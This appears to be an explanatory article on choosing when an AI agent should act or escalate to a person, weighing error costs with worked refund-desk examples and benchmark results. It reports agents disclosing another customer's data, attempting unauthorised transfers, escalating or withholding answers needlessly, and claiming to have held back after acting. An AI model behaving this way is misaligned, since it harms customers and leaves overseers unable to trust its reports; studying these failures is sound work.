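# Setting an AI Agent's Act-or-Escalate Threshold When Some Errors Cost More Than Others

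## Wrongful actions and unnecessary escalations

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can issue a refund, change a customer's record or run a command on a server. In production, these actions affect real customers and accounts. Most production agents can also escalate, which means handing a case or an action to a person instead of acting on their own.

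Before every action, an agent chooses whether to act or escalate, but this choice is easy to overlook because acting leaves no trace of the alternative. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the choice as implicit in everything an agent does. When an agent makes a tool call (a request to another program), generates a response or commits a change, it is choosing not to ask for guidance, even if it has never escalated a case.

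*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade agents' work, includes a simulated refund desk where an agent faces a simple choice between acting and escalating. The agent receives a customer's email address and an order number. It must verify the customer's identity, check the item's refund policy and confirm eligibility, then either issue the refund the policy allows or escalate. It should issue a refund in two of the six scenarios, once in full and once minus a restocking fee. It should escalate in the other four, where the purchase is older than the refund window, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the customer has already been refunded. The refund tool rejects nonexistent orders, repeat refunds, and amounts that are not positive or exceed the order total. It doesn't check eligibility, so the agent's judgement is the only safeguard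 against refunding an expired purchase or another customer's order.

### The four outcomes

An agent can choose wrongly between acting and escalating in two ways. A wrongful action occurs when the agent takes a wrong action on a case it should have escalated to a person. An unnecessary escalation occurs when the agent hands over a case it would have handled correctly.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated customers for testing agents, describes a wrongful action and an unnecessary escalation at a retail help desk. In one conversation, the simulated customer changed identity halfway through. The agent accepted the switch, authenticated the new name and disclosed that person's order information, which was wrongful regardless of the customer's behaviour. In another, a customer wanted a price difference paid as a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent explained that it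 could process an exchange only once per order and so could not change the refund method, then transferred the customer to a human anyway. The transfer was unnecessary because the agent had already refused the request, leaving the human nothing to do.

The gift-card case also shows that "acting" includes refusing. An agent that correctly refuses a request has handled it, and *CUEing User Simulators* counts a transfer as premature when the agent could have completed or refused the request itself.

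A case has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it needed a person and whether the agent acted or escalated. In statistics, the "positive class" is whatever a test is meant to find, which here means cases that need a person.

| | Agent escalates | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Case needs a person** | Correct escalation (true positive) | Wrongful action (false negative) |
| **Case does not need a person** | Unnecessary escalation (false positive) | Correct action (true negative) |

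Which row a case belongs in depends partly on policy. In the simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge*, the agent is supposed to escalate a request on an expired purchase, but a firm that lets its agent decline such requests would put the same case in the bottom row. Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which deals with software guards that decide which of an agent's proposed actions a human must see, models the correct label for an action as a spread of opinions across reviewers. It still uses one agreed label for measurement, as anyone counting errors must, so some apparent errors will be cases on which two sensible reviewers would have disagreed.

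The table also groups different kinds of error in its single cell for wrongful actions. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of always-on agents in a simulated workplace, distinguishes between agents that acted on the wrong record, audience or channel, agents that acted on the right target with wrong or incomplete content, and agents that reported the work done without having changed anything. Any single penalty for that cell is therefore an average over mistakes of very different severity.

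### Counting and pricing the errors

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a refund agent receives 10,000 cases, 500 of which need a person. Each escalation costs $5, roughly the price of a reviewer's time, even if it was unnecessary, because the reviewer still has to read the case. A wrongful action costs $100, including the refund and the clean-up. The example assumes that the agent's correct actions cost nothing and that the reviewer always gets the case right.

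The base rate is the share of all cases that really need a person, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.

Now suppose the agent escalates 1,350 cases, and 400 of them needed a person. Everything else follows by subtraction. The agent let 100 cases through that it should have handed over, made 950 unnecessary escalations, and handled 8,550 cases correctly on its own. Four rates describe this performance:

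- Recall is the share escalated among the cases that needed a person: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- The false-negative rate is the remainder, the share of those same cases in which the agent acted wrongly: 100 of 500, or 20%.
- Precision is the share that needed a person among the cases escalated: 400 of 1,350, or about 30%.
- The false-positive rate is the share escalated among the cases that did not need a person: 950 of 9,500, or 10%.

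Readers often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the agent escalates, while precision is the share of escalations that were necessary. When most cases are harmless, an agent that escalates only 10% of them can still fill 70% of the reviewer's queue with unnecessary escalations.

An agent's operating point is the setting it runs at and the resulting rates of wrongful actions and unnecessary escalations. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the setting is a threshold on a risk score. A guard scores each proposed action from 0 to 100, allows it if the score is below the threshold, and escalates it to a person otherwise. Lowering the threshold escalates more actions, so wrongful actions fall and unnecessary escalations rise. Raising it does the reverse. Neither change makes the guard better at telling risky actions from safe ones.

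An agent has an escalation threshold even if nobody chose one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave language models prediction tasks, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how accurate predictions in each situation tend to be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same OpenAI family. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions rather than actions such as issuing refunds or running server commands. Even so, a firm that swapped one of these models for the other could get a very different escalation queue without changing its instructions.

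Expected cost gives a common unit for comparing operating points. It is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by how often that outcome occurs. For the refund agent, each escalation adds $5 and each wrongful action adds $100. The two crudest policies, never escalating and always escalating, are useful reference points.

| Setting | Escalations | Wrongful actions | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Expected cost |
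|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 500 | 0% | undefined | 0% | $50,000 |
| Escalate 1,350 cases | 1,350 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 10% | $16,750 |
| Always escalate | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 5% | 100% | $50,000 |

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases, 500 of which need a person. Failing to escalate one of those 500 costs $100, and having a person review any case costs $5. Never escalating then costs 500 × $100 = $50,000, and always escalating costs 10,000 × $5 = $50,000. The two are equal because the average case has a 5% chance of a $100 loss, an expected loss of $5, which is also the price of a review. If only 200 cases needed a person, never escalating would cost $20,000, and if 1,000 did, it would cost $100,000. Always escalating would cost $50,000 either way.

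Escalating every case costs the same as escalating none in this example, so any savings come from the agent's judgement about which cases to escalate. An agent that escalated half its cases at random would spend $25,000 on 5,000 escalations and lose another $25,000 by missing about 250 cases that needed a person. The total would again be $50,000, as it would for any other random share. The agent saves money only when the cases it escalates are more likely than average to need a person. If it identified the 500 such cases perfectly, the total would fall to $2,500. The setting in the middle row, at $16,750, achieves 70% of that possible saving.

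The cost ratio, R, is the cost of one wrongful action divided by the cost of one escalation. R is 20 here, and it determines the act threshold. The agent should act if its chance of being right is above this threshold and escalate if it is below.

The example's most important assumption is that the reviewer stays equally reliable however many cases are escalated. A reviewer who reads 10,000 cases, nearly all of them harmless, will probably read the last less carefully than the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models the reviewer's reliability as falling as escalations accumulate, and minimises expected cost with the resulting errors included. An unnecessary escalation then costs more than its $5, because it also makes the next necessary one slightly less likely to get proper attention.

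### When the action is the positive class

Some authors instead treat action as the positive class. Precision is then the share of the agent's actions that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted actions that it took. Wrongful actions lower recall when escalation is the positive class, but here they lower precision.

*AutoBuddy* uses this convention. Its agents look for work and open tasks on their own initiative, so missing a needed task lowers recall and opening an unneeded one lowers precision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a recall of 0.975 with a precision of 0.691. It opened 53 unwarranted tasks per run, 17 of which were requests addressed to someone else. The low precision means that the model acted too freely, but a reader who assumed that escalation was the positive class would conclude that it escalated too often and would try to correct it in the wrong direction.

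An agent's precision and recall depend on whether acting or escalating is the positive class, and swapping the labels does not convert one pair of figures into the other. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) reports on an autonomous healthcare agent that was meant to download only authorised exams. It downloaded 137 of the 142 authorised exams and 11 of the 314 unauthorised ones. With downloading as the positive class, precision is 92.6% and recall is 96.5%. The study did not include escalation, but holding back is the closest equivalent. With holding back as the positive class, precision is 98.4% (303 of the 308 exams left alone) and recall is 96.5% (303 of 314). The 11 wrongful downloads are 7% of everything the agent downloaded and 3.5% of everything it should have left alone.

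For the invented refund agent the gap is much wider. The middle setting has a precision of 30% and a recall of 80% when escalation is the positive class. When action is the positive class, precision is 98.8% (8,550 of the 8,650 cases in which the agent acted) and recall is 90%. A supplier could quote the higher pair in good faith, so it is safest to ask for the four counts, from which anyone can calculate both pairs.

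### Where the method comes from

Setting a threshold by weighing two kinds of error is much older than AI agents. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed signal detection theory in the 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a voltage that varies over time and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. The reject option, which lets a machine decline to answer, came out of work on character recognition. Chow (1957) was already attaching weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, although later work such as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to his 1970 paper. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarise his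 rule as rejecting whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. An agent deciding whether to ask a person faces the same problem, with asking in place of rejecting. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle in the form that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju adapt to language models, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, where a cost may be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The best decision can therefore go against the most likely state of the world. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

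## Why an accuracy figure misleads the person approving an agent

A firm can be right to approve the less accurate of two agents, for the same reason that Elkan's bank refuses the large transaction. Accuracy here is the share of all cases in which the agent chose correctly between acting and escalating. Approvers like it because it is a single percentage and a higher one sounds better, but it leaves out what the errors cost. When one error costs far more than the other, the more accurate setting can be much more expensive.

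### Two settings of the refund agent

In the refund desk example, 500 of the 10,000 cases need a person, each escalation costs $5, and each wrongful action costs $100. The firm has to choose between two settings of the same agent.

Setting A escalates 150 cases, 100 of which need a person. The agent wrongly acts on another 400 cases that need a person and handles the remaining 9,450 correctly on its own. With the 100 correct escalations, that makes 9,550 correct choices out of 10,000, or 95.5% accuracy. The reviews cost $750 and the wrongful actions cost $40,000, for a total of $40,750.

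Setting B escalates 1,450 cases, of which 450 needed a person and 1,000 did not. The agent takes only 50 wrongful actions. It makes 8,950 correct choices, so its accuracy is 89.5%. The reviews cost $7,250 and the wrongful actions $5,000, for a total of $12,250.

| Setting | Unnecessary escalations | Wrongful actions | Accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 500 | 95.0% | $50,000 |
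| A | 50 | 400 | 95.5% | $40,750 |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 89.5% | $12,250 |

B makes more than twice as many errors as A but costs less than a third as much. Moving from A to B adds 1,300 escalations, which cost $6,500, and prevents 350 wrongful actions, which would have cost $35,000. An approver who saw only the accuracy column would choose A, which is six points more accurate but costs the firm $28,500 more. B stays cheaper as long as a wrongful action costs more than about four times as much as an escalation.

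The top row is more worrying for an approver. An agent that never escalates is 95% accurate, because 95% of cases never needed a person. Setting A's 95.5% is only half a point better than never escalating, and they can't see this from the figure alone. B is less accurate than the agent that never escalates, but that agent costs four times as much to run.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives both errors the same weight: in the refund example, either one lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point. But their costs differ. An unnecessary escalation costs $5 more than acting correctly would have. A wrongful action costs $95 more than escalating would have, because the firm would have paid $5 for the review anyway. One wrongful action therefore adds as much cost as 19 unnecessary escalations. Ranking settings by accuracy would reliably pick the cheapest one only if a wrongful action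 cost $10, twice the cost of a review instead of 20 times.

Accuracy also depends mostly on the common, easy cases. An agent that got all 500 difficult cases wrong would lose only five percentage points. If only 1% of cases needed a person, rather than 5%, an agent that never escalated would be 99% accurate.

An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in the test. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested 124 combinations of model and surrounding software on 420 simulated office tasks, of which 105 were simple, 140 were of middle complexity and 175 were complex. The median pass rate was 83.8% on the simple tasks, 71.8% on the middle level and 56.6% on the complex ones, with an overall median of 67.9%. An agent with exactly those three pass rates would score about 81% in an office where 80% of the tasks were simple and 5% were complex, even though it was no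 better at any level. The study does not estimate how common each kind of task is in real workplaces, so a firm would have to reweight the three rates by its own caseload.

Third, an accuracy figure omits the severity of errors. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. When they searched the logs from four of the benchmarks, with help from language models, they found that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They note that actions like this would be catastrophic in a real product, but current evaluations rarely detect or penalise them. A pass-or-fail score counts a booking on the wrong card the same as a booking for the wrong seat, as one failed task.

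The $100 cost per wrongful action in the refund example also hides how much severity varies. Setting B's 50 wrongful actions could be 49 mistakes of $20 and one of $4,020, which average $100. Accuracy would be 89.5% whether or not one mistake was that large, so an approver also needs some estimate of how often such mistakes happen. Making that estimate is part of assigning costs to errors.

### The weighting inside the F1 score

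People who distrust accuracy when one class is rare often turn to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With escalation as the positive class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct escalations, FP the unnecessary ones and FN the wrongful actions. The thousands of routine cases that the agent correctly handled alone do not appear in the formula, so they cannot inflate the score. Setting A has an F1 of 0.31 and setting B has 0.46, which is the right order.

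The order is right partly by luck. Suppose the same agent has a setting C that escalates 500 cases, 250 of which needed a person. Setting C's precision and recall are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.50.

| Setting | Accuracy | F1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **95.5%** | 0.31 | $40,750 |
| C | 95.0% | **0.50** | $27,500 |
| B | 89.5% | 0.46 | **$12,250** |

Each measure leads to a different setting. Choosing by F1 is better than choosing by accuracy, but it leads to C, which still costs more than twice as much as B.

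F1 misleads because it sets an exchange rate between the two errors that nobody chose. At a score of F, catching one more case that needed a person offsets (2 − F)/F extra unnecessary escalations, or three at F = 0.5. Starting from setting C, an agent that caught one more such case and made three more unnecessary escalations would have an F1 of 502/1,004, which is still 0.5. At the refund desk's prices, the true rate is 19. The rate F1 uses also falls as the score rises, to 1.5 at an F1 of 0.8, so F1 gives less weight to wrongful actions as the agent improves.

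Swapping the positive class also reverses the order of the two settings. With action as the positive class, setting A has an F1 of 97.7% and setting B has 94.2%. F-beta, a more general version of F1, has an explicit weight for how much recall matters relative to precision, but that weight still isn't the ratio of the two errors' prices. A firm that knows those prices can calculate the expected cost directly.

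### A near tie between two real models

The refund desk is invented, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off in real models. It tested 17 models from several companies on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should do the job in the should-act version, but in the should-abstain version the change makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one should-abstain task, a user wants a briefing written from the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but the registry the agent has to check lists 2025 instead.

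The pairs keep an agent from scoring well by always acting or always refusing. The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. Either habit scores 0%, and an agent that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the agent passes only if the log of its tool calls agrees with a language model's judgement of whether its final message was a refusal. An agent that cancels a flight and then says it could not proceed therefore fails.

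On average, the models passed 80.6% of the should-act tasks and 59.1% of the should-abstain tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a paired accuracy of 59.5%. All 17 models solved 36% of the should-act tasks, but only 9% of the should-abstain tasks. Scoring only task completion would not have revealed this gap between acting and abstaining.

The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the should-abstain tasks that involved changing data, and on 61.8% of those that asked only for information. The judge classed a similar share of responses as refusals in both groups, at 63% and 62% respectively. If the models had been weighing the consequences of mistakes, they should have abstained more often where a mistake would be hard to undo. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5,000,000, and the transfers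 failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

Newer models were not reliably better at abstaining. Paired accuracy rose across successive Claude and Gemini models because they abstained correctly more often. Successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more of the should-act tasks but abstained correctly on fewer of the others. A firm that upgraded its agent because of a higher completion score could therefore get more wrongful actions.

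Even paired accuracy, a much better measure than completion rate, gives the approver no basis for choosing between the top two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, a difference well within the noise. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the should-act tasks and 65.4% of the should-abstain tasks, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only one of the 17 models that did better at abstaining than at acting.

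Which of them is cheaper depends on the base rate and the prices. If these pass rates held in production, 10,000 cases would produce the following failures:

| Share of cases that need a person | Model | Failures on cases to act on | Failures on cases to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 903 | 173 |
| 5% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,233 | 105 |
| 20% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 760 | 692 |
| 20% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,880 | 420 |

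At a 5% base rate, Opus avoids 68 failures to abstain but makes 1,330 more failures to act. It is cheaper only if one failure to abstain costs more than about 20 failures to act (1,330 / 68). At 20%, it avoids 272 and adds 1,120, so the break-even point falls to about 4. In the benchmark, where the agent should abstain on half of the tasks, it is about 1. The tie in the headline figure therefore applies to a firm where half of all cases need a person and both errors cost the same, which is true of very few firms.

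At the refund desk's prices, the two models would cost within $200 of each other over 10,000 cases if every failure to act were an unnecessary escalation. That assumption favors Opus. Should-act tasks are scored on whether the agent took the required actions, and an agent can fail by refusing without reason or by getting lost in a long series of tool calls. Pass rates on should-act tasks were 9.8 points lower when the task involved changing data, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of those longer sequences. A botched attempt may cost far more than the $5 it takes to read an unnecessary escalation.

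Some failures to abstain also do more harm than others. In 17.8% of the should-abstain runs across all models, the agent took no harmful action but stopped without telling anyone why. This counts as a failure in the benchmark, and a customer may wait days for an answer, but no money has gone to the wrong person. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back, which is probably the worst outcome for a firm because nobody would know to look for the damage. Anyone applying the break-even figures to a real decision would first need to separate these kinds of failure. The two models also ran in different agent software, each from its own developer, so some of the difference between them may come from the software.

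### Why test scores reward acting when unsure

One plausible cause of the 21-point gap between acting and abstaining is how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from leaving a blank. Guessing is better at any chance above zero, so a model tuned to score well on such tests learns to guess. The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

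Escalating is an agent's equivalent of leaving a question blank. A benchmark that scores only finished tasks gives no credit for escalating, whereas the accuracy figures for settings A and B gave credit for correct escalations. An agent maximizes that kind of accuracy by acting whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, but it maximizes a completion score by acting every time.

Accuracy can rank a model above another that makes far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but the peer-reviewed *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that its accuracy is slightly lower. Training can add to the problem. According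 to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), most reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only correctness, which does nothing to discourage guessing and often makes a model's confidence less reliable.

Caution can also lower a score needlessly. The instructions for AssistantBench, a test of web research, tell agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they withheld answers they had found when they were unsure whether they had enough information. For a firm, those are unnecessary escalations that count toward the cost of using the agent. A completion score correctly counts them as losses, but it gives the cautious agent no credit for the wrong answers it avoided.

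### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

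points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score will answer above the target and abstain below it. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the middle penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) It is Chow's rejection rule in the form of an exam instruction.

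At the refund desk, a correct action is $5 better than an escalation and a wrongful action is $95 worse. On the same scale, if a correct action earns 1 point, a wrongful one should lose 19, which corresponds to a target of 95%.

Error penalties are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The proposal adds that the test-taker would know the penalty, and that developers would build it into the benchmarks they already compete on instead of into separate hallucination tests that few people look at. When the penalty is stated, a single model can score best at every target by adjusting to each, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model scores best under one grader and a bold one under another. After GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers count and that it should make its best guess, it became more accurate than o4-mini.

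The proposal changes what a test rewards, but so far most models follow a stated penalty poorly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models they would gain 1 point for a correct answer to a medical exam question and lose points for a wrong one, with penalties reaching at least 25 points. The models hardly ever abstained, whatever the penalty, and their error rates stayed between 6% and 36%. On harder, graduate-level science questions, several models did respond to the penalty, but only a little. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on about 21% of these questions when the penalty was 100 points.

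*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same pattern. As the penalty rose, models kept answering, and their average scores fell below zero, worse than if they had always abstained. Explicitly telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging. They gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough, and all four had negative scores at the two highest targets. The researchers then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer watching a leaderboard would have dropped it. With the penalty stated, it raised every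 model's score at every target. At the 0% target, where abstaining earns nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for training a model to adjust its decision to whatever target the prompt contains, and notes that an earlier attempt failed to make behaviour vary with the target. A model that is good at the task won't necessarily be good at this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its results.

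All of these experiments used questions and answers, so a wrong answer only lowered the model's score. A single penalty also suits an exam better than an agent. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not distinguish between errors of different magnitude. An agent that can both correct a customer's address and refund an order would need a separate target for each action.

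## Putting a cost on each kind of error

The refund desk's two costs, $100 for a wrongful action and $5 for an escalation, each come from a short calculation that a firm can repeat for its own agent. The firm first lists the types of action the agent can take and the ways each type can go wrong. It estimates the cost of each kind of mistake from the loss, the share of that loss it recovers, the repair work and the later consequences. It then estimates the cost of an escalation.

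### Listing the actions and the ways they go wrong

An action type is a group of actions that do roughly the same thing and cause similar damage when they are wrong. The refund agent has four: refunding an order in full, refunding it minus a restocking fee, refusing a refund, and telling a customer about an order. It also looks up policies, but a wrong lookup does no harm until the agent acts on it, so lookups don't need a separate error cost.

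*AutoBuddy* describes three kinds of mistake that make a usable checklist for each type of action: wrong target, wrong content, and work reported but never done. A full refund has the wrong target if the agent pays a stranger for someone else's order. It has the wrong content if the refund window had closed or the agent forgot to deduct the restocking fee. The agent may also tell a customer that the money is on its way without issuing the refund, in which case the firm loses no money on the refund but receives a complaint a week later.

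Test logs reveal mistakes that nobody thought of in advance. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a digital wallet and had each buy data from simulated sellers on 80 tasks. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. The main fault was paying twice in 55 runs, paying above the listed price in another 55, and giving a wrong final answer in only 25. A firm that put a cost only on wrong answers would have missed the two most common faults.

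The agent can treat two mistakes differently only if it can tell them apart before it acts, so not every mistake on the list needs its own cost. Small and large refunds can have separate costs because the agent knows the size in advance. It doesn't know in advance whether a refund will go to a stranger, so the cost of a wrongful refund is an average over the ways it can go wrong, weighted by how often each happens.

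### Building up the $100

The price of one wrongful action is

w = L × (1 − r) + m × c + q × V,

where L is the amount lost, r is the share recovered, m is the minutes of repair work, c is the cost of a minute of staff time, q is the chance of a later consequence and V is the cost of that consequence. If a mistake can have several later consequences, each adds its own q × V.

The average wrongful refund is $80, of which the firm recovers 30% and loses the other $56. An employee spends 20 minutes finding the mistake, correcting the account and writing to the customer, which costs $12 at $36 an hour. That rate should cover everything the firm pays to employ someone, including payroll taxes and supervision. About 4% of these mistakes also lose the firm a customer who would have brought in $800 of future profit, which adds an average of $32. The total cost of a wrongful refund is $100.

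A mistaken refund can lose the firm a customer. Some customers leave when the firm asks for the money back, and others leave after the refund for their order goes to a stranger.

If every lost customer left because the firm tried to recover the money, the attempt would bring in $24 on average and cost $32 in lost customers, before any staff time. The firm would do better to write the money off, and the mistake would then cost $80 plus a few minutes to correct the account. The cost assigned to a mistake should assume that the firm responds in the cheapest reasonable way. Otherwise the agent will escalate cases to avoid a cost that the firm could avoid by responding differently.

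### When the agent refuses a refund it owed

A wrongly refused refund is also a wrongful action, but it needs its own row because the customer bears part of the cost. Suppose a refusal leaves the customer $80 short, and half of these customers complain and get their money while the other half give up. The average customer then loses $40. Each complaint takes 20 minutes of staff time, which adds an average of $6 per refusal. Customers who lose money they were owed are angrier than customers who have to return a windfall, so suppose 8% of wrongly refused customers leave, costing the firm an average of $64 per refusal.

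| | Wrongful refund | Wrongly refused refund | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money never recovered | $56 | $40 | none |
| Staff time | $12 | $6 | $3.60 |
| Customers lost | $32 | $64 | none |
| Delay | none | none | $1.40 |
| **Total** | **$100** | **$110** | **$5** |
| Paid by the firm | $100 | $70 | $5 |
| Paid by the customer | none | $40 | none |

A firm that looked only at its own costs would price the refusal at $70. If it also subtracted the $40 it wrongly kept, it would get $30, and its agent would refuse refunds far too readily. The table leaves out that $40 gain, just as it leaves out the gain of a customer who keeps a wrongful refund, because it counts what the rightful owner of the money lost.

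The gap between the firm's cost and the total cost can be much wider than this. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) compares the terms of five platforms, including Robinhood and Coinbase, that offer AI trading agents to ordinary investors, and finds that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. A mistaken trade can cost the customer thousands of dollars and the platform almost nothing. If the platform considers only its own costs when it sets the agent's threshold, it has little reason to make the agent ask first.

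### Pricing an escalation

A reviewer spends six minutes on an escalated case, which costs $3.60. The customer also has to wait, and the firm estimates the cost of that delay at $1.40. To check this estimate, the firm can work out how many customers would have to leave because of the wait to justify it. If each lost customer costs the firm $800, about one in 570 would have to leave.

The law can make escalations more expensive. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses in California will have to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. To respond this quickly, a firm needs enough staff for its busiest hours, and some of them will be idle at other times. If reviewers spend only 75% of their paid time on cases, six minutes of review costs eight minutes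 of pay, or $4.80 instead of $3.60.

Human review can be most of the cost of running an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of variable run costs for a customer service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, frequently make up only 20 to 25%. McKinsey describes no method or sample behind these shares, so they are a consultancy's estimate for one kind of bank agent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites the McKinsey figure to argue that banks should find out which checkpoints catch real problems and which only add delay.

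Converting a share of running costs into a cost per case also requires knowing how many runs are reviewed. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs when banks onboard new customers. If the same rate held in customer service, one review would cost between 14 and 38 times as much as the tokens for one run. This gives only a sense of scale, because the rate comes from a different workflow. The reviewers are often risk specialists, who cost well over $0.60 a minute.

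Neither of the refund desk's prices should include token costs if the agent uses about the same number of tokens whether or not it escalates. They shouldn't include fixed costs either. In one of McKinsey's examples, onboarding 2,500 customers a year with a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000, and onboarding twice as many costs $15,000 to $20,000. The average customer costs $4 to $6, but each additional one costs about $2. The price of an escalation should likewise be the cost of one more escalation. The $5 price applies only if the reviewer gets the case right. If the reviewer approves a wrongful refund, the cost rises to $105.

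### Where the figures come from

Most of the figures in the cost table come from records the firm already keeps. The refund log gives the amounts, the accounts department knows how much was recovered, and the ticketing system shows how long each correction took. But these records contain only the mistakes that somebody found. A wrongful refund that nobody notices costs the full $80, because none of it is recovered and no time is spent on a correction. To find out how common these unnoticed refunds are, the firm has to check a random sample of the refunds that no person reviewed.

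The 4% chance of losing a customer is the hardest figure to measure. The firm has to compare customers who were affected by a mistake with similar customers who weren't. If 10% of ordinary customers leave within a year and 14% of affected customers do, the firm needs roughly 1,000 customers in each group to distinguish the difference from chance. Until it has them, it should work with a range. At a 1% chance of losing the customer, a wrongful refund costs $76, and at 8% it costs $132, so the cost ratio is between 15 and 26. That may be precise enough to choose between settings A and B of the refund agent, since B was cheaper at any ratio above about 4.

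Complaints provide some of the information missing from the logs. They show what customers lost because of a mistake, including the time it took to get an answer, and which mistakes make people leave. But not everyone complains, so a firm that counted only complaints would underestimate the cost of wrongly refusing a refund, because it would leave out the losses of the half of customers who gave up.

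Public cases help a firm estimate the cost of mistakes it hasn't made yet, but that cost can be hard to determine even when a case includes a dollar figure. On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency traded mostly as a joke or a gamble. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and given it $50,000. Finder reports a loss of about $250,000, by the bot's own account. SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings* puts the intended gift at $300 to $320 and the value of the tokens at about $441,000 when the bot sent them. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

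The highest of these figures is eleven times the lowest. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the low sale price to limited liquidity, meaning there were too few buyers to take so many tokens at the quoted price. The owner would have had the same trouble selling quickly, so $40,000 is probably closest to what the mistake cost in money. Multiplying a quantity by its market price overstates the loss on any holding too large to sell at that price.

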